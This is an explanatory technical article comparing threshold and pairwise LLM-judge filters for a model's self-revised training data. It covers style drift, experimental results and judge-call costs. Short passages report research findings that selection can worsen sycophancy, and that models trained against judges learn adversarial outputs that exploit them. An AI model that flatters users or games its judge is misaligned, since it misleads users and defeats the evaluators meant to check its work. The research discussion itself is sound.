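Chen and colleagues then trained the reviser to make smaller changes, or none, when revision would help little. They scored the original and the reviser's first attempt and labelled each example by the difference. The label was "major revision" for a gain above 1.0, usually "minor revision" for a gain between 0.3 and 1.0, and usually "no revision" for anything less. After more training with these labels, the reviser improved 55.7% of the top-ranked responses it changed. That was well above the other revisers they tested, but 44% of its changes to these responses still brought no improvement.

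A weak original does not always come from a hard prompt, however. GPT-4 had ranked the responses within each prompt, so the results concern the answer effect, v, and provide little evidence about u. An original can be weak because the model answered an easy question carelessly, which is simple to repair, or because the question is research-level and neither the model nor the reviser can do better. Prompt E is an example of the second case, and both the pairwise rule and the threshold rule drop it. Comparing the revision with the original removes the extra penalty on hard prompts, but it keeps a hard prompt only if the reviser improves the answer.

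### How repeated selection changes style

A filter also changes how the model writes. Suppose the judge prefers a revision to an equally good original 73% of the time if the revision ends with a summary (a pull of g = 1) and 50% of the time otherwise. Filtering then multiplies the odds that a revision ends with a summary by about 1.46 (0.73 ÷ 0.50). If each round of training makes the reviser add summaries as often as they appear in its training data, the share of revisions with summaries will rise from 10% to 43% after five rounds, without making any answer better.

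The threshold rule partly limits this. If a summary adds half a point to the score, it helps only the revisions that would otherwise have fallen just short of τ. Once nearly all revisions pass easily, the filter stops favouring the summary. A chain of comparisons has no such limit, because each revision has to beat the one before. If a judge prefers longer answers and each accepted revision is 15% longer than the last, the text doubles in length after five acceptances.

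*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes a similar argument about length but doesn't test it. The argument is that repeated training on the top-scoring answers can lead a model to write in whatever way the scorer favours, even if the result is unnatural. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested behaviour. The experimenters took models with a known fault, had a reward model pick the best of several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on the picks. Selection tended to worsen sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reduced reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) in 13 of 20 runs, too few to rule out chance.

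A model can learn to exploit its judge whether the judge scores outputs or compares them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning against each kind of judge learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that a language model also judges.

Style can drift even when the filter checks only correctness. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the kept answers averaged 277 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 395 in the original data, and some included no reasoning. For the hardest problems, the average length fell by 56.5% over the five rounds, to 136 tokens. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since the filter keeps them along with worked solutions, and they will make up a larger share of the right answers on hard problems.

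In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B rewrite its own solutions to math problems as briefly as possible, without seeing the correct answer. A program kept a rewrite only if it was shorter than the original, reached the correct answer, ended naturally, and contained no phrases such as "Wait" or "double-check". It accepted 2,296 of 3,200 rewrites (71.75%). The accepted rewrites were 83.74% shorter than their originals, which averaged 1,997 tokens.

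The filter required shorter rewrites, so the shortening isn't evidence of a hidden bias. When the rewrites were the only training data, the model's accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 19.51% to 2.36%, although every rewrite had reached the correct answer. The average output fell from 3,922 tokens to 1,116. A model may need false starts and checks to find a solution, even if they can be deleted once the solution is known. The settings may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy, since Yin and colleagues had designed the rewrites to accompany another form of training, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. That training alone reached 65.76%. Adding the rewrites gave 65.97% and cut the average output from 19,046 tokens to 17,561.

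Checking revisions one at a time can't reveal this kind of problem, because each rewrite is a good answer when read alone. Before training, it helps to compare the whole set of kept revisions with the originals for length, common phrases and the amount of visible reasoning.

### Experiments on trained models

A literature search found no experiment that trained a model on the same revisions under both rules. The filtering studies mostly make one of two other comparisons. Some compare one rule with no rule, as He and colleagues did with their answer checker. Others compare judged data with the originals, as Cayir and colleagues did.

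The closest test comes from Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*. They had GPT-4o mini write 10,000 instructions, answer them, and improve the answers using feedback collected from a small set of excellent examples. The same model then compared each improved answer with the first one and preferred the improvement in about half the cases. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on various sets and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

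| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.90% |
| First answers | 10,000 | 38.99% |
| All revisions | 10,000 | 43.96% |
| Revisions judged better than the first answer | 4,000 | 42.64% |
| Revisions for instructions chosen to be dissimilar | 8,000 | 42.43% |

The pairwise rule's subsets beat random ones, so it did pick out useful examples. It did not improve on training on the full set, although the 1.3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of 1.7 on the full set's result. Either the rejected revisions or the extra instructions that came with them may have been worth training on. Mehri and colleagues dropped those instructions instead of keeping them with their original answers, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. It also didn't test a fixed score threshold.

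Selection made a larger difference in *ARIES*. For the first round of training a model on its own revisions, Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of choosing preference pairs, using the same starting model and 5,000 prompts with four successive answers each. One treated the last answer as better than the first, while the other used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the four. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 19.1% to 23.9% with the first method and to 32.7% with the second. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 39.9% and 46.1%, respectively. Picking the best and worst answers to the same prompt selects for gain, because the prompt effect cancels. But preference training also uses the worse answer, so better choices of what to avoid may account for some of the improvement.

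*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an older study from Google, compares scores with preferences more directly, though not for filtering. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with a language model as the rater instead of humans. In the standard method, the rater compared pairs of summaries in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to score new summaries during training. In the direct method, the rater scored each new summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one.

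With raters of the same size, people preferred the direct method's summaries to the standard method's 60% of the time. Against a model trained without reinforcement learning, the direct method won 74% of comparisons and the standard method won 68%.

This favours scores, but it doesn't show that a threshold makes a better filter. The standard method had an extra step that could introduce errors. Its reward model learned from summaries written before training began and became less reliable as the model's writing changed, whereas the direct rater needed no training. Both methods also ended up scoring one summary at a time, and neither used a cutoff. Both rewarded gain in the sense that the training algorithm subtracted an estimate of the expected reward for each post, which removes much of the prompt effect.

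Some evidence also suggests that a hard cutoff wastes information. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares two ways of using the same scores to train an image generator. A threshold of 0.5 kept 204,181 of 357,300 samples and gave them equal weight. The alternative gave higher-scoring samples more weight and did better on every benchmark reported. On several benchmarks, training on the thresholded set didn't improve the model's performance. Weighting may work as well for text revisions, but to avoid favouring easy prompts, the weights would need to come from score differences.

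### Combined rules and their cost

A developer who wants revisions that both score well and improve on the original can apply both rules. This adds a modest number of judge calls, because only the revisions that pass the first check need the second. In the six-prompt example, three revisions win their comparison, so comparing all six and then scoring the winners takes nine judge calls, or 1.5 per revision. Scoring first takes ten calls, because four revisions reach the threshold.

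Which order is cheaper also depends on prompt length. A comparison prompt contains two answers, so a comparison may cost up to twice as much as a score. If it costs exactly twice as much, comparing first would cost the equivalent of 2.5 scoring calls per revision, and scoring first about 2.3.

| Rule | Prompts covered | Mean level | Judge calls per revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only, otherwise drop the prompt | 4 | 8.00 | 1 |
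| Pairwise only, otherwise keep the original | 6 | 7.17 | 1 |
| Revision must win and reach τ, otherwise drop the prompt | 2 | 8.00 | 1.5 |
| Revision must win and reach τ, otherwise keep the original | 6 | 6.67 | 1.5 |
| Better answer must reach τ, otherwise drop the prompt | 4 | 8.25 | 2 |

Requiring revisions to pass both rules is a poor choice when the original is the fallback. The combined rule rejects D's revision for scoring 6 and keeps the original, which scored 3, so the training set ends up worse than with the pairwise rule alone.

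The last rule chooses the better of the two answers and then applies the threshold to it. It covers the same four prompts as the threshold rule but keeps the original for B, which raises the mean to 8.25. With error-free judging, it never does worse than the threshold rule on any prompt, because the better answer passes whenever the revision does. Applied to Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B, it would recover the 159 prompts that the threshold rule loses when revision makes a correct answer wrong. But many of the kept answers may be originals, which teach the model little if it wrote them.

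Using the both-orders rule for the comparison adds less than one call per revision on average, because a revision that loses the first comparison doesn't need the second. In the example, it adds an average of half a call per revision to each of the combined rules.

A filter can also test both conditions with two separate scores, by requiring s(x, y₁) ≥ τ and s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀) ≥ δ. The judge scores the original only if the revision passes the first test, so this takes 1.67 calls per revision in the example. However, both tests use the revision's score, so a revision that the judge overrates is more likely to pass each one. Comparing the two responses directly gives somewhat more independent evidence, and using a different judge for the comparison would make it more independent still.

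The fixed threshold and the comparison with the original can measure different qualities. Yin and colleagues' filter uses correctness as the threshold and length as the comparison, so a revision must have a correct answer and be shorter than the original. A program can check both, so the combination needs no judge calls.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives some support for adding a quality comparison to a pass mark. On hard questions, one version of preference training paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, while another had the model judge its own answers and choose which to pair. Accuracy stopped improving halfway through training with the random pairs, but kept rising until three quarters of the way through with the chosen ones. The pairs in the two versions didn't differ in correctness, so the judge added information that the pass mark didn't contain.

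The number of judge calls grows faster when the reviser writes several revisions of each original. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes three ways to judge n answers to one prompt. Scoring each answer takes n calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1). A compromise is to compare every other answer with one fixed answer, called the pivot, which takes 2(n − 1) calls if the judge sees both orders. With an original and four revisions, the totals are 5, 20 and 8. The original is a natural pivot for a revision filter because each comparison then directly measures a revision's gain. Using it as the pivot also avoids long chains in which each revision has to beat only its predecessor.
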